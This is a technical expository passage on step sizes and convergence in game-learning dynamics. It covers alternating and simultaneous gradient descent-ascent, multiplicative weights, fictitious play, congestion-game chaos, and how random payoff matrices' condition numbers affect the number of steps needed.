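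In exact arithmetic, the order of the steps doesn't affect the end result, but it can greatly change the players' distance along the way. For two pairs in the same game, the values of h are 0.357 and 0.679. Suppose the players start at distance one in the plane with σ = 3. Their distance reaches 4.6 if they use the larger value first but never exceeds 1.5 if they use the smaller value first, and it ends at 0.47 either way. In longer runs, Shugart and Altschuler found that rounding errors made some orders extremely unstable, so they recommend one that interleaves small and large steps. For four pairs listed from the smallest h to the largest, this order is first, fourth, second, third.

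The schedule makes more sense as an algorithm than as a description of self-interested players. In every round, one player moves against its own gradient, and the two have to agree on whose turn it is. They also need bounds on the singular values, and the Chebyshev schedule requires them to fix the number of rounds in advance.

Treating the players differently can also help when the payoff is curved. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities*, compare such methods with symmetric ones, including extragradient and optimistic GDA, which combine past gradients with the same weights for both players. They study quadratic games with smoothness constant L, in which the payoff is convex for the x-player and concave for the y-player. After T rounds, an asymmetric method can guarantee a gradient no larger than about L/T times the starting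 distance, while the best guarantee for any symmetric method is about 2.6 times as large. In both cases, the guarantee depends on finding a polynomial that equals one at zero and is small at every eigenvalue the game could have. These eigenvalues are real numbers between −L and L for the asymmetric method, but for symmetric methods they fill a half-disc in the complex plane, and no polynomial of the same degree can be as small over the whole half-disc.

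Equal and opposite steps can fail if the gradient is not linear. If the x-player's loss rises at a constant slope far from the minimum, a forward step and a backward step of the same length return the player to where it started. For general convex-concave games, Shugart and Altschuler therefore use the randomised schedule described earlier, in which each player moves forward on average. They prove that it converges for h below 1/(3L), in the sense that the average squared gradient falls like 1/T.

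## What changes when strategies are probabilities?

So far the players could choose any real numbers, so an unstable run could spiral outward without limit. That can't happen when strategies are probabilities, because a player with k actions must choose a point in the simplex, the set of vectors with k non-negative entries that sum to one. With two actions the simplex is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle. On the boundary of the simplex, at least one action has zero probability. The corners are the pure strategies, in which the player always plays the same action.

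A gradient step can leave the simplex. In projected gradient descent, the player then moves to the nearest probability vector. To find it, the player subtracts the same amount from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the entries sum to one. For example, a step that lands on (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4, 0).

Multiplicative weights needs no projection. Each player multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its payoff, then rescales:

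xᵢ′ = xᵢ exp(−η(Ay)ᵢ)/Zₓ and yⱼ′ = yⱼ exp(η(Aᵀx)ⱼ)/Zᵧ,

where Zₓ and Zᵧ make each set of probabilities sum to one. A positive probability stays positive under this rule, so the players can approach the boundary but never reach it.

### Drifting to the boundary

Suppose a game has an equilibrium (x∗, y∗) that gives every action a positive probability. A natural measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

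D = Σ xᵢ∗ ln(xᵢ∗/xᵢ) + Σ yⱼ∗ ln(yⱼ∗/yⱼ),

which is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit as any probability goes to zero. One round of multiplicative weights changes D by

η x∗·Ay − η x·Ay∗ + ln Zₓ + ln Zᵧ.

The first two terms cancel because, at such an equilibrium, each player's strategy leaves the opponent indifferent between all its actions, so x∗·Ay and x·Ay∗ both equal the value of the game. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln Zₓ is at least −ηx·Ay and ln Zᵧ is at least ηx·Ay. These two bounds sum to zero, so D never falls, and it rises in every round unless the players are at an equilibrium. For small steps, the rise is about ½η² times the variance of the payoffs across each player's actions, summed over both players, so the overshoot is proportional to η², as with simultaneous GDA.

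In matching pennies, D equals −½ ln(16p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), so the product of the four probabilities falls as D rises in every round. With η = ½ and a start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the x-player's probability of heads swings to 0.30 after 7 rounds, 0.85 after 15, 0.04 after 23 and 0.993 after 34.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, used this divergence to prove that the players move away from equilibria that mix all the actions and towards the boundary of the simplex. This holds even if the players use different step sizes or decrease them over time. If every equilibrium leaves some actions unused, play converges to the smallest face that contains all the equilibria, but moves away from the equilibria within that face.

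Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved that this drift occurs with any constant step size: for any positive threshold, there is a time after which at least one probability is always below it. Which probability is near zero can change over time. If the fully mixed equilibrium is unique and the step is small enough, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall below any given threshold and then recover above some fixed level.

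Random play doesn't bring the players back either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) considers any closed region strictly inside the simplex, for players who draw their actions at random and update on the results.

That paper proves that once the strategies leave such a region, the expected time until they return is infinite, provided the game has a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities.

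### Why the average can still converge

Because the strategies are bounded, low regret guarantees that the players' average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. The two players' average regrets sum to the duality gap of their average strategies, which is the total amount they could gain by deviating. For multiplicative weights with a fixed step size η, the general bound on average regret after T rounds is of order η + 1/(ηT). Players who know T can choose η near 1/√T and get a gap of order 1/√T. If η stays fixed while T grows, the bound levels off at order η, and Cheung notes that it is then unclear whether the averages converge to an equilibrium.

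For gradient descent in two-by-two games, they do. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied a version in which each player adds up its gradient steps without projecting them and plays the probability vector nearest to the total. In matching pennies, let P and Q be the totals for heads. Then p is P cut off at 0 and 1, q is Q cut off in the same way, and

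P′ = P + 2η(q − ½) and Q′ = Q − 2η(p − ½).

Bailey and Piliouras proved that if the game's only equilibrium is fully mixed and the players don't start there, then from some round on at least one player is always playing a pure strategy. Yet each player's regret is at most of order √T for any fixed step size, so the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium.

A run with η = 1 that starts at P = Q = 1 shows how both can be true. The totals move to (2, 0), (1, −1), (0, −2), (−1, −1) and so on, and both players always play pure strategies. Here are the results at the end of several laps.

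| Rounds played | Combined regret | Combined regret per round | Average q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.600 |
| 91 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.571 |
| 5,151 | 102 | 0.02 | 0.510 |

While neither player switches, the totals move along a straight line that keeps |P − ½| + |Q − ½| constant. They move outward only when a player switches, by the same amount each lap. Wider laps take longer. Here, each lap takes 16 more rounds than the last, so n laps take about 8n² rounds. The combined regret is the distance the two totals have moved from their starting values, divided by η. It grows by 4 per lap, so after T rounds it is about √(2T). Bailey and Piliouras use this run to show that no bound better than √T holds for every game and starting point.

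When steps are small, the totals move outward by about 4η per lap, and each total changes by η in most rounds. Late in a run, the laps therefore lengthen at about the same rate for any small step size, and the step size then has little effect on regret in this game.

The result depends on keeping the unprojected totals. Consider a game with payoff −4(p − 0.3)(q − 0.3) and η = ½, in which the players project after every step and continue from the projected point. If both start by always showing heads, they soon enter a nine-round cycle in which p averages 0.456, although its equilibrium value is 0.3. More rounds don't reduce this error. When players keep the totals, they also keep a record of how far past the boundary their payoffs have pushed them, and they have to reverse that excess before they switch.

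### Large steps and fictitious play

Fictitious play is an older rule in which each player chooses a pure best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. Gradient descent with totals approaches it as η goes to infinity, because the totals become so unequal that the nearest probability vector is a corner. At η = 1 in the run above, the players were already choosing best replies to their accumulated payoffs.

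Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages of fictitious play converge in every zero-sum game, but the bound on regret was weak, growing like T^0.94 with ten actions per player. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that regret grows only like √T. In 2014, Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted the strongest form of the conjecture by breaking ties between actions in the least helpful way.

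*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved the √T bound for a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors. Each game has three or more actions arranged in a ring. Each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with any others. The stakes can differ from one pair of neighbours to the next. Both players must start from the same mixed strategy and use the same rule, so they play identically in every round.

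Under these conditions, fictitious play has regret of order √T from every starting point, however the players break ties. Gradient descent has the same bound from almost every starting point if its constant step size is large enough for that point. The proof relies on the first update taking the players straight to a corner. A step size above 1/γ guarantees this, where γ is the smallest difference between the payoffs of any two actions in the first round. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, players who start at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have first-round payoffs of −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, so γ is 0.1 and a step size above 10 is enough. The excluded starting points are those where two actions have exactly equal payoffs, including every equilibrium.

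After that, the players move around the ring from corner to corner, sometimes spending a few rounds on the edge between two corners. The stays at corners get longer, roughly in proportion to the accumulated regret, which gives the same square-root growth as in matching pennies.

This proof works because a large step keeps the players away from the interior, where their movements are harder to track. Lazarsfeld and colleagues leave open whether smaller constant steps also give √T regret. In their simulations, large constant steps gave lower regret than steps of order 1/√T.

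### When the boundary acts as friction

In the unconstrained game, alternating GDA conserves the quantity derived earlier, which keeps the players on a closed curve. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* tracks this quantity, or energy, when the players project onto the simplex after every step. If the equilibrium is fully mixed and the step is small enough, the energy falls when the players hit the boundary and otherwise stays constant. In rock-paper-scissors, the players lose energy each time they hit the boundary until their orbit fits inside the simplex, and then they cycle without touching the boundary again.

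The duality gap of the average falls like 1/T in two settings, with different conditions on the step.

| Game | Starting point | Step limit | Bound on the gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fully mixed equilibrium | Any | Smallest equilibrium probability divided by ‖A‖ | (9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT) |
| Any | Close to an equilibrium | 1/(2‖A‖) | (9 + 7η‖A‖ + δ²/128)/(ηT) |

δ also determines how close to the equilibrium the start must be. To find δ, list the positive equilibrium probabilities and the payoff losses from using each action the equilibrium doesn't use, with the losses divided by ‖A‖; δ is the smallest number in that list. Keeping the step size within the limit of 1/(2‖A‖) therefore doesn't guarantee convergence from an arbitrary start, and a player who doesn't know the equilibrium can't check whether the start is close enough.

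In matching pennies, both step limits are ¼, so the first bound is 44/T. With 100 actions, the smallest probability is at most 0.01, so the first limit is at most 0.01/‖A‖, compared with 2/‖A‖ in the unconstrained game. Zhou showed that fully mixed equilibria are also exponentially rare in large random games. In a game without one, the energy can rise in some rounds, and the players can reach the face that contains the equilibrium and then leave it.

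There is numerical evidence that the 1/T rate holds more widely. The same study computed worst-case gaps over all bilinear games on bounded convex sets for runs of 5 to 50 rounds, using the best constant step for each length. The gap approached a 1/T rate for alternating GDA but only 1/√T for simultaneous GDA. In random games with up to 60 actions for one player and 120 for the other, the gap for alternating players with a step of 0.01 fell like 1/T over a million rounds. Simultaneous players with the same step, who also projected after every round, failed to converge. For alternating players, the gap was roughly proportional to 1/η across the step sizes tested, so larger steps reduced it.

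### Rules that set their own step size

Regret matching has no step size to choose. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much better it would have done by always playing that action. The player then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies the totals by ten and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Programs that solve large poker games use rules of this kind at every decision point, where the scale of payoffs varies too much from one point to another for a single step size to suit them all.

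The rule still has an effective step size, because a new payoff changes the probabilities less when the totals are large. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) analysed a version called IRO-PRM⁺. It resets negative totals to zero and, like optimistic GDA, predicts that the next payoffs will equal the last ones. A correction in each round stops the prediction itself from changing the length of the vector of totals. That length never decreases, and Li and Huang prove that it converges to a finite limit, so the effective step size shrinks and then levels off.

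Near a unique equilibrium where every unused action is strictly worse, the players' strategies follow the same equations as optimistic GDA. The effective step therefore has the limits derived earlier, 1/√3 for simultaneous play and 2/3 for alternating play, each divided by the largest singular value of a matrix. This matrix is the payoff matrix restricted to the actions in use, with the value of the game subtracted from each entry. When the effective step is below its limit, the last iterate converges exponentially.

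Li and Huang tested the simultaneous limit by rescaling the totals at the end of converged runs and slightly disturbing the strategies. The players moved away from the equilibrium in all 860 trials with an effective step above the limit, and in none of the trials below it. Moving away increases the totals, which shortens the step. By the end, at least 98% of the runs were back below the limit. No one has proved that a run starting from zero totals always settles below the limit.

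The main experiment used 240 random games with 3, 5, 10, 25 or 50 actions per player. The table shows how many games had a last iterate whose duality gap fell below one millionth within 30,000 rounds and stayed there. IREG-PRM⁺ is a related rule that looks ahead as extragradient does, and PRM⁺ is an earlier predictive rule without the length correction.

| Rule | Step size | Payoff evaluations per round | Games solved |
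|---|---|---|---|
| IREG-PRM⁺ | Sets itself | 2 | 236 |
| IRO-PRM⁺, alternating | Sets itself | 1 | 228 |
| IRO-PRM⁺, simultaneous | Sets itself | 1 | 218 |
| Optimistic GDA | Tuned for each game | 1 | 216 |
| PRM⁺ | Sets itself | 1 | 167 |

Nearly all the failures of IRO-PRM⁺ were in games with 50 actions. It solved about as many games as tuned optimistic GDA, but in the late phase of a typical game, simultaneous IRO-PRM⁺ reduced the logarithm of the gap at only 0.72 times the rate, so it needed about 40% more rounds for the same improvement. With 50 actions, each round also took six times as long as a simplex projection. The advantage of IRO-PRM⁺ is that it doesn't require a step-size search for each game.

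### One long step and one short step

Multiplicative weights can also converge in the last iterate if the players look ahead. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) use a long step ξ to predict the opponent's reply and a short step η for the actual move. When ξ is very large, the prediction is almost a best reply, and players who start from uniform strategies in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 approach an equilibrium exponentially fast until the duality gap is of order η.

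Reaching the exact equilibrium requires a shorter look-ahead. Convergence is again exponential if the equilibrium is unique, η is small enough and ηξ is below one. But the proof of the first phase needs ηξ to be larger than 1/η. No single ξ satisfies both conditions, so Fasoulakis and colleagues propose changing it partway through.

The method can have high regret even though its last iterate converges. If the look-ahead strategies count as rounds of play, regret in matching pennies can grow in proportion to T when ξ is large. In the same game, gradient descent with η = 1 has regret that grows only like √T, but its last iterate never settles. Without the limits on probabilities, that step would multiply the players' distance from equilibrium by √5 in every round, and their averages would diverge too. With those limits, a step of 1 is acceptable for computing the equilibrium from the averages,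 but a poor choice for a player whose opponent can predict their next move. The guarantee for averages also depends on the players having opposed interests. In coordination games, large constant steps can produce regret that grows in proportion to T.

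## Why do coordination games diverge differently?

In a coordination game, both players receive the same payoff from their interaction, so both now follow the gradient of σxy upward. The point (0, 0) is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can change the payoff alone while the other stays at zero. But both gain if they raise their strategies together. The shared payoff is saddle-shaped, rising from the equilibrium along the line x = y and falling along x = −y.

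### Escape along hyperbolas

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players follow

dx/ds = σy and dy/ds = σx.

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that x + y grows like e^(σs) while x − y shrinks like e^(−σs). Their product, x² − y², stays constant, so the players move along a hyperbola. Unless they start on the line x = −y, they eventually move away from the equilibrium and never return.

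With a = ησ, one round of alternating gradient ascent gives

x′ = x + ay and y′ = y + ax′ = ax + (1 + a²)y.

The update matrix has determinant 1 and trace 2 + a², so its eigenvalues are

1 + ½a² ± a√(1 + ¼a²).

Both are positive and they multiply to one, so one of them exceeds one at every step size. The conserved quantity in the zero-sum game came from adding the changes in x² and y². Here, subtracting the second change from the first gives

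x′² − y′² + ax′y′ = x² − y² + axy.

For a = 1, players who start at (1, 0) move to (1, 1), (2, 3), (5, 8) and (13, 21). The conserved quantity is 1 at each of these points, while xy rises from 0 to 1, 6, 40 and 273.

Kim and Bailey prove the general version. If u and v are the players' strategies measured from equilibrium, alternating ascent conserves

‖u‖²/η₁ − ‖v‖²/η₂ + u·Av.

In coordination games, the minus sign in the conserved quantity lets both distances grow without limit while the quantity stays fixed, so it never confines the players. In zero-sum games, the corresponding quantity keeps the players on an ellipse when the steps are short enough.

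Smaller steps have opposite effects in the two kinds of game. The table shows growth over an elapsed time of 10 with σ = 1, measured along the escaping direction for the coordination game.

| Step size η | Zero-sum, simultaneous | Coordination, simultaneous | Coordination, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 15,127 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 13,781 | 21,935 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 20,959 | 22,026 |
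| Continuous limit | 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |

Discrete steps cause all of the growth in the zero-sum game, whereas in the coordination game the players would diverge even without them, and discrete steps slightly slow the divergence. The players in the coordination game diverge because they succeed in raising a payoff that has no upper limit.

### Committing to one action

When strategies are probabilities, the escape has to end somewhere. Suppose two players each choose between two actions and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If they choose the first action with probabilities x and y, each expects to earn

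½ + 2(x − ½)(y − ½).

The saddle is now at x = y = ½, where each player chooses the two actions with equal probability. Away from it, the players can increase their payoffs until they reach one of two pure equilibria, where both always choose the first action or both always choose the second.

This coordination game is a potential game, meaning that when one player changes strategy alone, a single function, the potential, changes by as much as that player's payoff. Here the potential is the payoff the players share. Under multiplicative weights with very small steps, it rises at a rate equal to the variance of the payoffs across each player's actions, summed over the players. It can't rise forever, so play settles, and from most starting points it settles at a pure equilibrium because the mixed one is a saddle. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential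 Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results showing that, across the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family, an equilibrium attracts every nearby starting point only if it is pure.

Taking turns also keeps the potential from falling, even with long steps. A multiplicative-weights update moves probability towards actions that do better against the opponent's current strategy, so it raises the player's payoff, and hence the potential, as long as the opponent's strategy stays fixed. If both players update at once, long steps can lower the potential.

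### Two players who keep missing each other

Exponential weights is another name for multiplicative weights. With two actions, the rule is easiest to follow in terms of log-odds, u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)). In the matching game, simultaneous players update

u′ = u + η(2y − 1) and v′ = v + η(2x − 1).

Suppose they start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.2 with η = 4.62. The second player favours the second action, so the first player's log-odds fall by 4.62 × 0.6 = 2.77, from 1.39 to −1.39, and x falls to 0.2. By the same calculation, y rises to 0.8. The players have swapped strategies, and they swap again in every later round. Their choices match only 32% of the time, although either player could match half the time by always choosing the same action.

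This is an oscillation example from Wang and colleagues, rescaled so that a match pays 1. They study symmetric games with two actions each. Let ε₁ be the advantage of the first action over the second when the opponent plays the first, and ε₂ its advantage when the opponent plays the second. When ε₁ is positive and ε₂ negative, as in the matching game, they prove that players who initially favour opposite sides of the mixed equilibrium converge to some equilibrium if

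η < 8/(|ε₁| + |ε₂|).

Players who start on the same side reach a pure equilibrium at any step size. In the matching game, ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = −1, so the step size limit is 4, which the example exceeds. If all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, any step size η below 2 is safe.

The limit on the step size η comes from the direction along which the saddle attracts players. Players who start with y = 1 − x keep that relation, and their log-odds u follow u′ = u − η·tanh(u/2). Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies u by about 1 − η/2. If η is between 2 and 4, the players overshoot the equilibrium but end each step closer to it. If η is above 4, they overshoot and end each step farther away.

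### Two drivers and two roads

Congestion games are potential games in which the cost of a resource rises with the number of players using it. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and each road costs its users half the number of drivers on it. The potential is the sum, over both roads, of the road's cost with one driver, with two, and so on up to the number actually there. It is 1.5 if the drivers share a road and 1 if they don't. A driver who leaves a shared road for the empty one reduces both their own cost and the potential by 0.5.

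Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, showed that long steps can prevent convergence even in this game. If both drivers pick the first road and both respond to the congestion at once, they meet again on the second road. The same thing can happen with probabilities. If the drivers start with identical strategies, they stay identical, and one equation describes them both:

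u′ = u − R(x − b),

where x is the probability of taking the first road, b is its value at the mixed equilibrium, and R measures how strongly the drivers respond. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, R = η(|ε₁| + |ε₂|).

In the first example from Palaiopanos and colleagues, the update multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, with ε = 1 − e^(−10), so the step size is 10, R = 10 and b = ½. Starting from 0.40, x moves to 0.64, 0.30, 0.76, 0.19 and 0.84, and approaches a cycle between 0.145 and 0.855. Almost every start where both drivers have the same x leads to this cycle. The average of x is exactly ½, but each driver's average cost is about 0.876 per round, compared with 0.75 for staying on one road. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds even though the average strategy is at equilibrium.

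Their second example makes one road 40% more expensive per driver and uses ε = 1 − e^(−40), which gives R = 24 and b = 0.75. After three rounds, a start at 0.4 leads to 0.24 and a start at 0.5 leads to 0.997. The result is below the start in the first case and above it in the second, so by continuity some start in between returns to itself after three rounds. That cycle runs through roughly 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of length three has cycles of every length. Such a map also has an uncountable set of starting points whose paths, taken in pairs, repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again, which is called Li–Yorke chaos.

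With two drivers, both examples depend on identical starts. If the drivers in the first example start at 0.40 and 0.41, they move to (0.62, 0.65), (0.26, 0.36), (0.59, 0.86), (0.04, 0.72) and (0.004, 0.996), so within five rounds they have almost settled on different roads. Wang and colleagues prove that, if neither driver starts out committed to one road, unequal starts always end at a pure equilibrium in such games, whatever the step size. The gap between the drivers' log-odds never shrinks, and it grows by at least a fixed factor whenever both drivers cross the equilibrium value in the same round. Both can cross only while they are fairly close to that value, so this happens a limited number of times. Eventually they land on opposite sides of it and then move steadily apart. The proof requires both drivers to use the same step size, and the case of more than two actions remains open.

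Palaiopanos and colleagues also found a linear rule that avoids the cycles. It multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, whereas the exponential rule multiplies it by (1 − ε)^cost. They prove that in every congestion game, with any ε that keeps the multipliers positive, the linear rule lowers the expected potential in every round until play stops changing. They compare the two rules at the same ε, but the steps are not equally long. In the first example, the linear rule responds near equilibrium as the exponential rule would with R = 4, which is well within the stable range.

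### Why crowds can keep cycling

The cycles are more robust in a large population than with two drivers. Two drivers respond to each other, which magnifies any difference between them. In a large population, all drivers face the same road costs, so with a common step size their log-odds change by the same amount and the differences between them stay constant.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied such a crowd, with road costs proportional to traffic. The fraction x on the first road follows the same equation as the identical drivers, and R is now proportional to the total traffic. Doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling the step size. Near equilibrium, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − Rb(1 − b), so the equilibrium repels nearby starting points when

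R > 2/(b(1 − b)).

For b = ½, the limit is 8, as in the two-player condition. Above this limit, almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle. As R grows, nearly everyone takes one road in one round and the other road in the next, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum.

If b is anything other than ½, a large enough R produces Li–Yorke chaos. For b = 0.7, the equilibrium loses stability at R ≈ 9.5. At R ≈ 11, the crowd alternates between 0.5 and 0.9, and its average cost is 19% above the optimum. This two-round cycle becomes unstable at R ≈ 12.9, and a four-round cycle replaces it. The cycle length doubles further before the dynamics become chaotic.

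Throughout all this, the average of x still converges to b. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

x̄ − b = (u₀ − u_T)/(RT),

and the log-odds stay bounded because the crowd always turns back before either road is completely empty. Average cost and regret don't benefit, since they depend on how far x swings and not only on its mean. Chotibut and colleagues show that a driver's regret per round approaches the total traffic times the average of (x − b)², when that average has a limit.

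Decreasing the step size eventually helps, but it can take a long time. If b = ½ and R starts at 800 and falls like 1/√t, R drops below 8 only after 10,000 rounds. If traffic grows fast enough to offset the smaller steps, R never drops below 8.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, extended these results to rules with other penalties on abrupt changes. If r(x) is the penalty, the equilibrium attracts nearby starts when

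R < 2r″(b).

The entropy penalty, which gives multiplicative weights, has r″(b) = 1/(b(1 − b)), so its limit is the one given above. A logarithmic barrier, r(x) = −ln x − ln(1 − x), raises the limit at b = ½ from 8 to 16. For both penalties, every start with traffic on both roads converges when R is below the limit.

This isn't true of every penalty. Bielawski and colleagues combined entropy with a modified logarithmic term and set b = 0.61, which gives a limit of about 3.28. They proved that at R = 3.25, play converges to the equilibrium if it starts close enough, but the same game also has Li–Yorke chaos. In their simulations, play from one start settled at the equilibrium, while play from another kept moving erratically. So even if small disturbances die out near an equilibrium, the step size may not be safe from every start.

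## How does adding strategies affect step size and speed?

In the unconstrained game, the number of strategies k affects the speed of convergence only through the singular values of A, so adding strategies doesn't slow learning by itself. As de Montbrun and Renault point out, the convergence factor of optimistic GDA depends on the singular values and the step size η but not on k. If A is the identity matrix and η is just below ½, optimistic players cut their distance from equilibrium tenfold about every seven steps, however many strategies they have.

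One can also build a game with 500 strategies from 250 separate copies of the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Its singular values are still 3 and 1, so it has the same step limits and convergence rates as the small game. If every copy starts as far from equilibrium as the small game did, the total distance is about 16 times as large, and extragradient needs about 60 more steps to reach the same total accuracy.

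In most games, though, adding strategies changes the singular values.

### Why the step limit falls

Suppose the entries of A are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that each has variance 1/3. For a fixed vector y of length one, each entry of Ay also has variance 1/3, and Ay has length of about √(k/3). The direction that A stretches most gets about twice that. Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, review the general result, the Marchenko–Pastur law. For independent entries with mean zero and variance one, the squared singular values divided by k spread over the range from 0 to 4, so the largest singular value is near 2√k. Uniform payoffs therefore give

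‖A‖ ≈ 2√(k/3).

The limit for alternating GDA, 2/‖A‖, is then about √(3/k). The table gives estimates of this limit and of what happens if players tune their step to 0.3 in a game with 20 strategies and keep it in larger games.

| Strategies k | ‖A‖ | Alternating limit on η | Growth per step at η = 0.3 | Planes that diverge at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 0.39 | None | None |
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.17 | 10-fold | 31% |
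| 500 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 58-fold | 67% |

The step-size limits for extragradient and optimistic GDA fall in the same proportion. Simultaneous GDA has no stable step size in any of these games, but it diverges faster in larger ones. With η = 0.01, the distance in its fastest plane grows about fourfold over 1,000 steps at k = 20, and by a factor of about 10¹⁴ at k = 500.

Using a large game's step size in a smaller game is safe but slow. A step size tuned for k = 500 is a fifth of what a game with k = 20 allows. For small step sizes, extragradient's pull towards equilibrium is proportional to η², so it would need about 25 times as many iterations in the slowest planes.

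If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, ‖A‖ is at most k, and a matrix of ones reaches this bound. For random games, the bound becomes looser as k grows. At k = 500, it limits the step size for alternating updates to 0.004, about 19 times smaller than a random game requires.

### Why the condition number grows

The k singular values of a random square matrix spread over a range that grows like √k, and they don't thin out near zero. For uniform payoffs, neighbouring values near zero are about 1/√k apart, and the smallest is usually within that distance of zero. Because the largest grows like √k and the smallest shrinks like 1/√k, the payoff condition number κ typically grows in proportion to k.

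Alan Edelman worked out the limiting distribution for Gaussian payoffs in the 1980s. As Edelman and Sutton, in *Tails of Condition Number Distributions*, restate it, for large k the probability that κ exceeds xk is about

1 − exp(−2/x − 2/x²).

The median κ is about 3.7k, which is 73 for k = 20 and 1,800 for k = 500. One game in ten has κ below about 1.5k, one in ten has it above 20k, and one in a hundred has it above 200k. For large x, the probability that κ exceeds xk is close to 2/x, which falls so slowly that the mean of κ is infinite. *Average-case complexity without the black swans* uses this as an example of an average dominated by rare inputs, since most such matrices are well conditioned. The median therefore describes a typical game better than the mean does.

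The result also holds for payoffs that aren't Gaussian. Tao and Vu proved that the smallest singular value has the same limiting distribution for any independent entries with mean zero, variance one and enough finite moments. *On the Spielman-Teng Conjecture* (Sah, Sahasrabudhe and Sawhney, 2024) gives a sharper estimate for unusually small values. With bounded payoffs scaled to variance one, the probability that the smallest singular value is below ε/√k is close to ε when ε is small, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with k.

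Games are much better conditioned when the players have unequal numbers of strategies. For an N by n random matrix with entries of variance one, most singular values lie between √N − √n and √N + √n, according to *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010). If one player has twice as many strategies as the other, the upper end of this range is 5.8 times the lower end at any size. This helps less when strategies are probabilities, because both players generally use the same number of actions at the equilibrium of a random game.

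### How many steps that costs

In a plane with effective step a = ησ, extragradient multiplies the squared distance by 1 − a² + a⁴. The best step balances the slowest and fastest planes, which gives η²‖A‖² = κ²/(κ² + 1). For large κ, the effective step in the slowest plane is then about 1/κ, and each round removes a fraction of about 1/(2κ²) of the distance there. A tenfold reduction takes about

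2 ln(10)·κ² ≈ 4.6κ²

steps. Optimistic GDA has the same dependence on κ, but the largest η²‖A‖² it allows is 1/3, so it needs about three times as many steps.

Averaging can make the number of rounds grow with κ instead of κ². If alternating players use η = 1/‖A‖ and start at distance d from equilibrium, their conserved quantity keeps them within √3·d of equilibrium, and so within 2.73d of their starting point. The identity for time averages then implies that their average after T rounds is within 2.73κd/T of equilibrium. Restarting from the average every 7.4κ rounds cuts the distance by at least a factor of e each time, so a tenfold reduction takes at most about 17κ rounds. This works because the players rotate in each plane at a speed proportional to a, whereas extragradient's pull is proportional to a².

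The following estimates use the median κ for a random game.

| Method | Steps per tenfold reduction | k = 20 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic GDA, best step | 13.8κ² | 74,000 | 47 million |
| Extragradient, best step | 4.6κ² | 25,000 | 16 million |
| Alternating GDA with restarts | At most 17κ | 1,250 | 31,000 |
| Chebyshev schedule with negative steps | 2.3κ | 170 | 4,200 |

Extragradient uses two gradients per player per step, and the other methods use one. The step counts in the first two rows depend on κ², so they vary widely between games of the same size. The worst tenth of random games need at least 30 times as many steps as the median game.

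These figures describe the late stages of a run, when only the slowest plane still matters. Suppose extragradient players use η = 0.7/‖A‖ and start equally far from equilibrium in every plane. At any large k, the distance falls tenfold within 60 steps in about half the planes, and within about 1,500 steps in 90% of them. In a typical game with k = 500, the total distance takes roughly 26,000 steps to fall tenfold, and about 20 million more to fall tenfold again. By then, most of the error is in the few slowest planes.

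Error in those planes has little effect on payoffs, because the gradient there is σ times the distance from equilibrium, and the smallest singular value at k = 500 is typically about 0.014. Players who care about what they could gain by deviating may therefore be satisfied long before their strategies are accurate.

Some guarantees on the duality gap therefore leave out κ. In August 2026, Fasoulakis and colleagues reported 1/√t as the best known last-iterate rate that applies to every zero-sum game on probabilities, with a constant that depends on the number of strategies but not on the payoffs. It is still unknown whether an exponential rate can depend on dimension alone.

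Players who learn from sampled payoffs need more rounds when they have more strategies. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives an algorithm for players who also see each other's actions. With k actions, its gap after t rounds is, with high probability, at most of order √(k/t), apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve the dependence on k or t. So a game with 500 actions needs about 25 times as many rounds as one with 20 to reach the same gap, however well conditioned it is.

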